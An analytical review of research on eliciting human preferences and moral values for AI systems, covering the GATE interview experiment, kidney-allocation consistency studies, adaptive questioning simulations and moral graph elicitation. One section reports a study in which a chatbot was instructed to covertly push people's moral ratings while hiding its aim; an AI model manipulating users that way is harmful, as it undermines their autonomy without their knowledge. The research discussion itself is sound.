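The clearest experimental evidence about language and examples comes from people teaching people. In *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), pairs of participants played a game in which collecting some objects gained a point and collecting others lost one. An object's value depended on its colour, shape and fill, which gave eight kinds of object. The learner had eight seconds to collect objects but could not see their values. The teacher could see the values, and after each round either sent the learner a message or demonstrated by replaying the level. After ten rounds, the learner stated the value of each kind of object.

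The rules had three levels of complexity. An easy rule used one feature, such as pink objects being good, while a harder one was that filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes were good. In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, learners who received messages knew significantly more at the end than learners who watched demonstrations, and the gap was wider for complex rules. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.045).

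In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, the researchers prevented some teachers from seeing the features. These teachers knew which objects were good but not their colour or shape, so they had to write messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". Their messages taught much less than those of teachers who could see the features, while demonstrations worked about as well as before. Even with easy rules, pairs whose teacher wrote messages without seeing the features scored fewer points over the game than pairs who used demonstrations.

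A teacher who cannot see the features is much like a person who can judge cases but cannot say why, and for such a person examples would be the safer method. Someone who can name what matters to them should do better with words, if the rule is complicated enough. Carmen's rule combines two conditions, need and no harm to the owner, so it falls between the game's easy and harder rules in complexity. Sumers and colleagues did not test a rule of that kind, so it is unclear whether language would help her much more than examples.

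The two methods also divide the work differently between teacher and learner. With the harder rules, teachers found it easy to give demonstrations, but learners found it difficult to work out what they meant. When teachers wrote messages and could see the features, both found the task easy. In AI elicitation the learner is a machine, so a designer may be happy to leave it the harder job of interpreting examples. This potential advantage of examples could not show up in an experiment with human learners, and it only helps if the predictor can find the rule.

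*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a related pattern in software agents. Agents that taught by demonstration did better when the task was relatively easy, but as it became harder, they declined and agents that used language improved. These agents had to develop their own way of communicating, so they are a poor model of GPT-4 reading English.

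None of this shows that questioning is better than writing. In the experiments by Sumers and colleagues, teachers sent messages to a learner who could not reply. The messages were closer to user-written prompts than to an interview, except that the teacher saw how the learner played the next round and could correct misunderstandings. Sumers and colleagues note that their design prevented the repairs people make in ordinary conversation.

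In *Show or Tell?* (2020), an earlier study with a similar game, many teachers who could chat with the learner immediately named the most valuable objects, pink circles, but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. A learner could have filled this gap by asking "What about triangles?" The omission resembles what Bond and colleagues found, although the teachers in *Show or Tell?* had all the relevant facts on screen.

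### Disagreement between people

If everyone gave the same verdicts, a system would not need to learn anything about the individual. Li and colleagues found that the answers to their test cases had an average entropy of 0.77 bits. A specification cannot remove more uncertainty about an answer than exists, so any method could add at most 0.77 bits per case, on average, for a predictor that already knew how people in general answered.

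A perfect specification could improve accuracy over always guessing the common answer by at most about 22 to 38 percentage points, depending on how disagreement was spread across the cases. The limit would be about 22 points if every case split people roughly 78 to 22, but the cases varied widely. If people split evenly on 77% of the cases and agreed completely on the rest, the average entropy would still be 0.77 bits, but guessing the common answer would be right only 61.5% of the time, which leaves about 38 points to gain. Any other mixture with the same average entropy falls between these two extremes.

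This limit applies equally to prompts, labels and questions. It can explain why the differences between them are small in some domains, since two good methods will both approach it, but not why one method does better than the others. Li and colleagues report only one average for all three domains, so their results don't show whether there was less room for improvement on bread than on articles.

A specification can also help by giving GPT-4 information it lacked about how the participants in general would answer. If Carmen's transcript shifts GPT-4's predictions toward more sympathy for hungry thieves, they may improve on cases where nearly everyone agrees with her. The researchers could test how much of GATE's gain is specific to the individual by giving GPT-4 another participant's transcript and measuring how much of the gain remains.

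The results also depend on how well the predictor can use each kind of input. GPT-4 used pairwise choices poorly, which is a reason to be cautious when comparing labels with questions. Comparing questions with prompts is safer because both give the model ordinary text, but GPT-4o's different results for email addresses show that the choice of predictor still matters.

### Testing whether the conversation matters

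GATE suggests topics to the person and adapts its questions to their answers, while a user-written prompt involves neither. The experiment by Li and colleagues had no group that answered a fixed list of questions, so it could not separate the effects of these two differences. In the email address task, the instructions for prompt writers did suggest one topic by asking which symbols were permissible and in what positions. Prompts still did badly on that task, but one hint about symbols would not remind people of domain endings such as .edu.

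A better experiment would have four groups with the same time limit and the same predictor.

| Group | Reminders of topics | Separate questions | Questions depend on the person's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided prompt | No | No | No |
| Prompt with a list of topics | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| GATE | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the list of topics improved prompts as much as GATE does, the main problem with written prompts would be that people forget to mention things. If fixed questions did better than the list, that would mean breaking the task into small parts helps. Only a better result from GATE than from fixed questions would show that adapting the questions to the person is worthwhile.

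The fixed questions would have to be as good as GATE's own. The simplest way to ensure this is to give each person the questions that GPT-4 asked somebody else. Both groups would answer the same questions, and only whose answers had prompted them would differ. Some questions would need editing, since a follow-up about running makes little sense to someone who hasn't mentioned it. The experiment would also need far more than 30 people per group, because the difference between a good fixed list and an adaptive one is probably smaller than the difference between questions and prompts.

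The existing transcripts could give a first indication of how much it matters to adapt questions to each person's answers. GPT-4 asked its first question before the participant had said anything, so any gain from the first answer cannot come from adaptation. Li and colleagues have already scored the human transcripts turn by turn, to compare them with simulated users. GATE's advantage appeared early and then levelled off, so the first answer may account for a good part of it. If so, a short form with the same few questions for everyone might serve people nearly as well as a live interview, and they could answer at their own pace.

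## Why is the advantage unproven for moral judgements?

In the moral part of the GATE experiment, questions did not do significantly better than written prompts, and nobody labelled a ready-made set of cases. The simplest explanation is that too few people took part. Other research suggests that an advantage might also be small or hard to detect because people agree on many moral cases and, where they disagree, often change their own answers from one day to the next. They may also weigh the same fact differently in different situations. But any of these problems would explain the contrast with news articles only if it affected moral judgements more than reading tastes, and most of the relevant studies looked only at moral judgements.

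### Few participants and familiar verdicts

With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference. But the groups for the article task were no bigger, and open-ended questions beat prompts there. The true advantage may be smaller for the bread question, or people's scores on it may vary more. The advantage could also be just as large but hidden by chance.

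The advantage would be smaller if GPT-4 could predict most moral verdicts without being told anything about the person. The published results do not show how much was left to learn from each person about the bread cases. A study of another moral subject gives a better idea because it measured how often people disagree with each other and with themselves.

### The kidney-allocation study

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of imaginary patients who needed a kidney and asked which one should get the only kidney available. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many people depended on them. Participants did up to ten daily sessions of 60 comparisons over two weeks. The researchers repeated six comparisons in every session, changing the patients' positions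 or the order of the features so that people would be less likely to notice the repeats. They chose three to be easy and three to divide people.

The study recruited 30 people, then 82 more for a second run with slightly different features. The analysis included only those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first run and 52 in the second. These samples were small and mostly from the United States, and the participants had no personal stake in the decisions.

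On the easy comparisons, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. Four comparisons across the two studies divided people, with less than 75% choosing the same patient. On these, participants departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time, although the abstract gives a higher range of 10–18%. Some participants never changed their answer to a divisive comparison, while others chose each patient about half the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly consistent on all six comparisons.

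Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated comparisons they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (an average of 13.7 seconds versus 9.1 in one comparison). The number of differences between the patients didn't seem to matter much. People were 99% consistent on one easy comparison in which the patients differed in all five features, as they did in the three divisive comparisons.

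The closeness of the decision mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and added up the weights to score each patient. On the divisive comparisons, people changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close. Some of them may not have changed their views at all, because a person who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without contradiction.

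The researchers also looked for changes in how people made their decisions. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% agreement | 73.4% agreement |
| Different sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different sessions of an artificial person with one fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

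Even the artificial person's models differed somewhat, because 60 answers are not enough to learn the rule exactly. Real people's models differed significantly more, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people changed how they decided. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, add that many participants' weights in Boerstler and colleagues' study varied considerably from session to session. But the artificial person never made a mistake. Someone with fixed weights who occasionally gave the wrong answer would also produce models that differed, so the comparison does not show how much of the variation was a real change of view.

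The table also gives some support to the idea that a model can do fairly well by assuming typical views. On average, two models of the same person agreed only about six percentage points more often than models of two different people. This gap probably understates how much people differ, because the researchers used all of a person's sessions to compare different people but single sessions to compare a person with themselves. Agreement also varied widely between pairs of people, from about half of the comparisons, which is no better than chance, to 96%.

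### The best possible accuracy

A predictor that always gives the same answer to the same case can't be right more often than the person gives their usual answer. On the four divisive kidney comparisons, its average accuracy can therefore be at most 86% to 90%.

| Main trade-off between the patients | Always guessing the majority's choice | Always guessing the person's usual choice |
|---|---|---|
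| Ten more years of life, or a dependant and a longer wait | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| No serious crimes, or a child and no alcohol | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Five more years of life and an extra dependant, or a longer wait | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Five more years of life and two dependants, or a longer wait | 71.9% | 87.9% |

If people departed from their usual answer 18% of the time, the top of the range in the abstract, the limit would be 82%. The true limits are probably a little lower than those in the table, because counting a person's more frequent answer makes them look more consistent than they are. Someone who answered by tossing a coin in each of ten sessions would appear 62% consistent on average. But a predictor could exceed the limit if it took account of when a person changed their mind. If someone chose one patient throughout the first week and the other throughout the second, the predictor could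 simply predict their latest answer each time.

Even with these limits, predictions for the divisive comparisons would be 16 to 34 percentage points more accurate if they were based on a person's usual choice instead of the majority's. The gain would be almost nothing in the easy comparisons, where nearly everyone agreed. For the bread experiment, the share of test cases that divided people may therefore matter more than how often people changed their minds. The limit on accuracy may also be higher in that experiment, because participants judged the test cases within minutes of specifying their views, not days later.

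Inconsistent verdicts also make it harder to tell two methods apart. Suppose that one method leads GPT-4 to give Carmen's usual answers a probability of 0.8, and another leads it to give them 0.7. If she always gives her usual answer, the average p(correct) is 0.8 for the first method and 0.7 for the second. If she departs from it 15% of the time, the averages are

0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71

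0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.64

The gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.07. If scores varied between people as much as before, an experiment would need about twice as many participants to detect the smaller gap. Unstable judgements could therefore be part of why 30 people per group were too few.

### The cost of inconsistent answers

Inconsistency also reduces how much a system learns from each question. A reliable answer about the parent short of food is worth 1 bit. If a person gives the answer that does not fit their rule with probability e, it is worth only

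1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

For an error rate of 15%, H is 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.85 × 0.23, or about 0.61. Each answer then gives 0.39 bits of information, more than 60% less than an error-free answer. Identifying one of the four rules takes 2 bits, so dividing 2 by the number of bits per answer gives a lower limit on the average number of questions.

| Error rate | Value of an evenly splitting question | Questions needed, at least |
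|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 2 |
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 2.8 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 3.8 |
| 15% | 0.39 bits | 5.1 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 7.2 |

A system that assumes perfect answers may even choose the wrong question. By the usual calculation, the question about the parent is a better first question than the one about the starving person and the large shop, which is worth 0.81 bits. But if people answer the question about the starving person reliably and the one about the parent wrongly 15% of the time, the question about the starving person is worth twice as much. The kidney study suggests this concern is realistic. Boerstler and colleagues note that difficult comparisons reveal the most about where a person draws the line, and those were the ones people answered least consistently.

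Asking the same question again helps if the errors are independent. If someone answers wrongly 15% of the time, the majority of three answers will be wrong only 6% of the time. But in a five-minute session, people are likely to remember and repeat their first answer, or to be in the same mood each time.

People who label ready-made cases can make the same errors as people who answer a chatbot's questions. It is hard to say whether written prompts are less prone to them, because Li and colleagues asked each person to write only one. Carmen might describe her principle in the same words every day and still waver over the poor baker. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people's values are generally stable even when they apply them inconsistently. If so, a specification that states values may be more reliable than one made up of verdicts, but it would still have to predict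 inconsistent verdicts.

### Simulated people who change their minds

Choosing questions adaptively carries an extra risk because early answers influence which questions come later. If an early answer was wrong, or the person has since changed their mind, the later questions may be badly chosen. Keswani and colleagues (2024) used simulated people to test how much this matters.

Each simulated person chose between pairs of options described by 3 to 15 features. In most tests, the person had a weight for each feature and chose the option with the higher weighted total. A program presented 5 to 50 of these pairs, estimated the weights from the person's choices, and then predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new pairs. The researchers averaged the results over 50 simulated people and compared three ways of choosing the next question.

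- **Random choice** picks any pair.
- **Version-space choice** picks the pair that the program's current model finds hardest to call.
- **Bayesian choice** picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, the measure that OPEN also uses.

In the first set of tests, people changed their preferences once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some started to ignore every feature except one, some went from considering one feature to considering all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. Both adaptive methods always did better than random questions before the change. After it, the Bayesian method usually recovered when there were five features, overtaking random questions within 10 to 20 comparisons in several tests. When there were ten features and the change came after 20 or 30 comparisons, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the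 session, and sometimes did worse. Their earlier questions had focused on details of preferences the person no longer had.

In the other tests, the program had the wrong kind of model or people's answers were noisy. The researchers simulated two kinds of noise. With response noise, a person has fixed weights but sometimes chooses the wrong option, mostly when the scores are close. Preference noise means the person's weights vary slightly from question to question.

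| Problem | Where adaptive questions did better than random ones | Where they did about the same or worse |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows "if-then" rules, but the program adds up weights | Bayesian, slightly, after 30 comparisons with many features | Both methods, with few features |
| The importance of one feature depends on another | Both, after 30 comparisons, if this is true of only a few features | Little or no lead when it is true of many |
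| The person uses features the program cannot see | Both, if only a few features are missing | Little or no lead when many are missing |
| Response noise | Bayesian, even with a lot of noise; version-space with a little | Version-space with a lot of noise |
| Preference noise | Only when the noise is very small | Both methods, at almost every level of noise |

So the source of an inconsistency matters as well as its size. In the kidney study, people changed their answers most often when the patients' scores were close, which is consistent with response noise. If noise is the cause, a Bayesian method should still be worth using, but if people's weights differ from day to day, adaptive questions may have little or no advantage over random ones. The study's data don't clearly separate these possibilities, and both may be true.

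The simulations are only indirect evidence about GATE. They compare ways of choosing a question, not questions with prompts, and the simulated people can only choose one of two options. A real person can tell a chatbot "I've changed my mind about that", and a language model can then disregard the earlier answer. The program in the simulations gave old and new answers equal weight, although Keswani and colleagues suggest it could discount the old ones. Even if adaptive questions were no better than random ones, questions would still work as reminders.

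The simulations are more relevant to OPEN, which works much like the Bayesian method. Their results would be a good reason to test OPEN against random questions before using it for moral dilemmas. But they do not explain why moral judgements should be harder than reading tastes. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that instability, noise and the wrong kind of model can also be problems outside morality. They focused on moral preferences partly because mistakes there can do more harm.

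### When features do not add up

Many systems that learn from choices assume that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The philosopher Shelly Kagan criticised this assumption in moral theory in his 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy". According to Keswani and colleagues, he argues that the weight of one moral consideration can depend on the others, and that an act's moral status is not always the sum of its parts.

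Interviews with members of the public show the same thing in practice. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. They first asked each participant which features of a patient should count, then had them choose between patients in three comparisons and explain their choices. In the first comparison, two features that the participant had called relevant favoured different patients. The other two were divisive comparisons from the study by Boerstler and colleagues.

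Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise did not treat a feature as a simple scale. One saw little difference between a patient with one dependant and one with two, because losing a parent would be terrible in either case. Others counted waiting time only once it was long enough to threaten the patient's life. Two said that child dependants matter only when the patient or the children are young.

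A system that adds up fixed weights cannot represent that last view. Suppose two young patients need the kidney. One has a child, and the other has waited two years longer. The participant chooses the parent. If both patients are old, the participant chooses the one who has waited longer. No fixed pair of weights fits both choices, because a child counts for more than two years of waiting when the patients are young and for less when they are old. A model would need an extra term for the combination of youth and children, and with many features there are far too many combinations to ask about each one.

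Some rules with two conditions don't have this problem. Carmen's rule can be written as a points system, with one point for need, one for no harm to the owner, and permission only at two points. So can the other three bread rules. People's real views about bread may well be more complicated than these four rules, but the GATE experiment did not test this.

Even if they are, this is a weak explanation for the GATE result, because GPT-4 can apply a sentence like "children matter only if they are young" directly, without adding up weights, whether it comes from a prompt or from an answer to a question. If anything, moral views that depend on combinations of facts are a reason to let people describe their values in words.

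*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) instead changes the statistical model, using models based on people's rules of thumb. It tests them on the kidney data of Boerstler and colleagues and on simulated decision-makers who follow rules reported in the interviews. The paper reports high accuracy and a clearer account of how people decide than standard methods give. But each simulated decision-maker answered 1,000 comparisons, far more than a person could answer in five minutes.

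### Asking for reasons as well as choices

The interviews also show some of the reasons people change their answers. While explaining their opinions, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said that a patient's working hours should be irrelevant, then realised during a comparison that they might indicate quality of life. This change would look inconsistent in a survey that recorded only choices, but a system that also had the explanation could identify the participant's new reason.

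Six participants were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision. People who lack a fact may assume different things on different days. In the bread cases, a person told only that the baker is poor might imagine one day that the loaf was the baker's dinner, and another day that it would have gone stale. A chatbot could ask which facts would change the person's answer, while fixed labels would record only the "yes" or "no".

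Keswani and colleagues therefore suggest adding short interviews to surveys. When they showed participants descriptions of five decision strategies, many chose the one that assigns a weight to each feature, but they could not give precise weights. Some also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The reasons participants gave for their choices between particular patients were more revealing. These results support using interviews to present a concrete case and then ask "Why?", which is possible with the variant of GATE that invents cases.

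The interviews included only three comparisons per person, too few to show whether reasons improve predictions. The experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues comes closer to showing this, since people's corrections to a model's inferences about their moral views made its predictions more accurate. But the median session lasted about 14 minutes for moral dilemmas and 10 for films, both much longer than the five minutes allowed in the GATE experiment. If moral cases take longer to read and think about, a fixed time limit gives the system fewer answers to learn from.

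Reasons can also distinguish people whose verdicts are the same. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) measures separately whether humans and language models give the same moral verdict and whether they give similar reasons for it. The paper does not assume that a model's stated reasons caused its verdict. The same caution applies to people, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews could have missed considerations that participants did not mention. Someone may say they excused a starving thief because of the thief's hunger, when they actually did so because the shop was large. Asking whether they would also excuse a starving thief who stole from a poor baker could test this.

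## Does being questioned change what a person thinks?

Asking someone whether they would excuse a starving thief who stole from a poor baker may reveal a view they already hold or lead them to form one. In the GATE experiment, Li and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4's questions changed people's verdicts, but their check could have missed quite large changes. In a later study, a chatbot instructed to persuade people did change their moral ratings. Questions can also affect what people do afterwards, since those who answered an assistant's questions checked its suggestions less carefully. Whether changing someone's mind is a problem depends on what the specification is for.

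### Preferences formed while answering

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, repeats a comparison between three views of preference and three baseball umpires. On the first view, people have values and report them with some error, like an umpire who calls pitches as he sees them. On the second, people know their values directly, like an umpire who calls pitches as they are. On the third, people often construct a value when somebody asks for it, like an umpire who says of pitches, "they ain't nothing till I call them". According to Slovic, decades of experiments fit the third view best.

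The best-known experiments used pairs of bets. One pair came from a study in a Las Vegas casino, where each chip was worth 25 cents.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, to win 12 chips | 1/12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2/12, to win 79 chips | 10/12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

People chose each bet about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they priced the riskier bet higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher. Such a person can lose money without playing either bet, by buying the riskier bet at their own high price, swapping it for the safer bet they prefer, and selling that one at their own low price.

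Slovic attributes much of this to the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the amounts that could be won, while choosing draws more attention to the chances of winning. In one set of studies, such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money. After much effort, economists made the effect disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which people face when they tell a chatbot about their morals.

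These results violate procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same preference. Slovic avoids calling the choice the true preference and the price a distortion of it. If neither is the true preference, we can't say which way of asking is more accurate until we specify what the answers should predict.

The GATE experiment scored methods by how well they predicted people's yes-or-no verdicts. That is useful if a system has to make yes-or-no decisions, but the methods might rank differently if people rated how wrong each theft was or said how much the thief should repay. The test may also favour methods that ask for yes-or-no answers, which could be one reason yes-or-no questions scored higher than prompts in every domain in the preprint, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

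Questioning may also change the verdicts themselves, but the formula for effort and accuracy treats a person's own answers, f, as the same whichever method the system uses. Suppose Emma has never thought about the case of the parent short of food, and would say "yes" or "no" with equal probability. No predictor could then have an average p(correct) above 0.5 on that case. If a chatbot asks her about it and she settles on "yes", she might repeat that answer in the test with a probability of 0.9. A predictor that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 would then score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is 0.32 above the previous maximum, although the system has discovered nothing about what Emma thought before she was asked.

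Unlike Emma, Anna has a firm rule against stealing and would give the same verdict however anyone asked her. The bets were also unfamiliar, and people may have more settled views about theft than about gambles. The three umpires could each be right about different people, or about different cases for the same person.

Preferences people form this way may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) report that preferences that shifted during a decision returned to their starting level within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Participants answered the GATE test cases straight after the elicitation, so their answers could have reflected views that would have faded by the end of the day.

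### The check in the GATE experiment

A system can raise its score by making people easier to predict, so Li and colleagues checked for this. For every test question, they plotted the share of people who said "yes" after writing a prompt against the share who said "yes" after answering GPT-4's questions. If questioning had made people more lenient about stealing bread, for example, most of the points for bread questions would lie on one side of the diagonal. The points stayed close to the diagonal, and the researchers concluded that talking to the model had not shifted people's preferences.

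This is reasonable evidence against a large shift in one direction. It is much weaker evidence about whether individuals changed their minds, because the groups contained different people and nobody judged the test cases both before and after the questions. Suppose 15 of 30 people would approve of a theft, and questioning leads five of them to disapprove and five of the others to approve. A third of the group has changed its mind, but the share of "yes" answers is still 50%. Such changes are quite plausible, since a question about the baker's losses might make one person stricter while a question about hunger makes another more lenient.

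The shares are also imprecise because the groups were small. For bread, 30 people wrote prompts and 91 answered one of the three kinds of questions. On a case that divides people evenly, chance alone could produce a difference of about 20 percentage points between groups of these sizes. A shift on one or two cases could easily go unnoticed, although a shift on all 28 would be easier to see.

Writing prompts might also have changed people's views, since the prompt writers spent up to five minutes thinking about when stealing bread is right. If writing prompts and answering questions had the same effect, the plot would show no difference between the groups. A third group that judged the cases without any preparation would have helped detect this. Five minutes is also a short time, so the result can't rule out an effect from a long interview, or from an assistant that asks about someone's values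 every day.

### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

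For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the person had given a rating above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four acts, a control chatbot talked about harmless subjects, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

| Average rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
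|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row includes only 26 people because the others gave no low ratings for the chatbot to try to raise. In the abstract, Teng and colleagues give effect sizes of 0.735 to 1.576 standard deviations right after the conversation, and 1.038 to 2.069 two weeks later. They describe the effect as growing stronger, but neither the strict nor the lenient ratings differed significantly between the two measurements.

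The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker than it looks in the table. People who give an unusually high rating one day tend to give a lower one next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. This happened in the control condition, where ratings that started above 5 fell significantly over the two weeks, while those that started below 5 rose slightly. These changes largely cancel in the control average, much as opposite changes could cancel in the GATE plot. The high ratings that the chatbot had already lowered did not fall significantly further, so the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings narrowed in the lenient direction. The immediate effect is more secure, because it remained when the researchers compared high ratings only with high ratings and low ratings only with low ones.

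Teng and colleagues also conclude that people were unaware of the influence, because the people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still like it.

### Directive questions and neutral ones

The persuasive chatbot relied largely on questions. It was instructed to ask about the reasons for a rating and then to bring up considerations "through questions and comparisons". It was also instructed to make people either stricter or more lenient while hiding that aim, and it selected considerations to match. It emphasised foreseeable harm and the duties of a person's role to make someone stricter, and motives and the pressure of circumstances to make someone more lenient. GATE, by contrast, is instructed only to ask questions that reveal what the person thinks.

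The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can change people's moral ratings when instructed to. It doesn't show whether neutral questions would do the same, because nobody received neutral questions about the acts. The control chatbot also ended its replies with questions, but about topics like pets.

The experiment doesn't rule out that neutral questions also change people's ratings. The persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, except when their rating was exactly 5. An even-handed discussion that reminded people of whatever they had overlooked might also make strict people more lenient and lenient people stricter. A third condition, with neutral questions about the same acts, would have shown how much of the change came from the chatbot's pushing and how much from thinking about the act for five minutes.

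In practice, the two kinds of questioning can be hard to tell apart. Consider these questions about stealing bread.

- Would it matter if the thief had not eaten for three days?
- Would it matter if the shop threw away its unsold bread every evening?
- Would it matter if the baker had to go without dinner?
- Would it matter if other people started stealing as well?

Each question is fair, and its answer would help a predictor. But someone asked only the first two spends the session thinking about excuses, while someone asked only the last two thinks about harm. A language model could produce such a one-sided list without anyone intending it, because some considerations come up more often in its training data. Designers could test whether the choice of questions changes people's verdicts by asking one random group the first two and another the last two, then comparing their verdicts on the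 same cases.

### Less checking after clarifying questions

Questions can also change how people treat what the system does next. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied this with 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as finding a flat or arranging a dinner. Half received a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers.

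Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. In one example, the person needed a smart lock installed within a week and could choose whether to install it themselves. Each participant saw one correct recommendation and two that each broke one requirement. For instance, the assistant might respect the person's wish to install the lock themselves but suggest one that would take two weeks to arrive.

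| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Agreement that the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Some of the extra acceptance is good, because people who had stated their preferences had less reason to ask for changes. But acceptance of faulty recommendations rose almost as much as acceptance of correct ones. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. People therefore seem to have felt that this task was settled, rather than that the assistant was more reliable overall.

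People who had answered questions were also less likely to catch a mistake in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about. When the broken requirement was in that part, 60% accepted the recommendation unchanged, and they named the mistake in 23% of cases. When it was in the part the assistant had not asked about, 43% accepted the recommendation unchanged, and they named the mistake in 37% of cases. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may have felt the conversation had dealt with the part they were asked about, or may have looked at it less closely because it visibly followed their wishes. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

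Every faulty recommendation still followed the preferences the assistant had asked about, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an assistant asks for a preference and then ignores it. People might notice that more easily, since the recommendation would contradict something they had just said.

None of the decisions was a moral one, but the finding matters for any specification that people are supposed to check, such as a written value profile. If an interview makes Carmen feel well understood, she may approve a summary that covers need but leaves out harm to the owner.

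### Recording a view or improving it

One view is that the specification should contain what the person thought before the system questioned them. If the aim is to represent someone, an interviewer who changes their views has failed, just as a pollster who changes voters' minds has failed. Who controls the interviewer also matters, because a biased human interviewer affects a few hundred people, while one language model could question millions and nudge them all the same way. Teng and colleagues fear that reliance on chatbots could reduce the diversity of people's opinions. A system that collected values after causing such a shift would record the resulting agreement as if it were genuine.

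The other side replies that a first answer is often a poor statement of what someone cares about. Emma had no prior view for the system to record. Someone who forgot about the baker might be glad of the reminder and consider the new verdict their own. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) make this case in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, arguing that people's values "change productively over time" as they meet new situations and notice things they had missed. Averaging everyone's current values would lose that learning.

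They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for meeting an old friend might consider whether it is open, which is only a practical matter, and whether it allows an intimate conversation, which reflects a value. By this definition, "pro-life" and "pro-choice" are slogans rather than values, and "freedom" is too vague to count as one.

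Their method, moral graph elicitation, has two main stages. In the first, GPT-4 interviews each person about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If the person answers with a slogan, GPT-4 asks what good thing it protects, when they have lived by it, or what somebody they admire would pay attention to. GPT-4 then writes a card listing what the person pays attention to, and the person can edit it.

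In the second stage, participants read short stories, written by GPT-4, in which somebody moves from one value to another, and say whether that person became wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters. When most participants agree that the person became wiser, the researchers add a link from the old value to the new one, forming a network called the moral graph. They find the leading values with PageRank, a method that also ranks web pages by their links. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, both judgements raise D's score.

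Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median session took 15 minutes. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small circle of contradictory judgements. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented. After seeing one value that others had judged wiser than theirs and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought their own had ended up in a fair position. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. Participants also reported leaving with a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

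In the abortion case, women with relevant experience most often expressed a value called "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more judgements, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers see this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are, but one example is not strong evidence.

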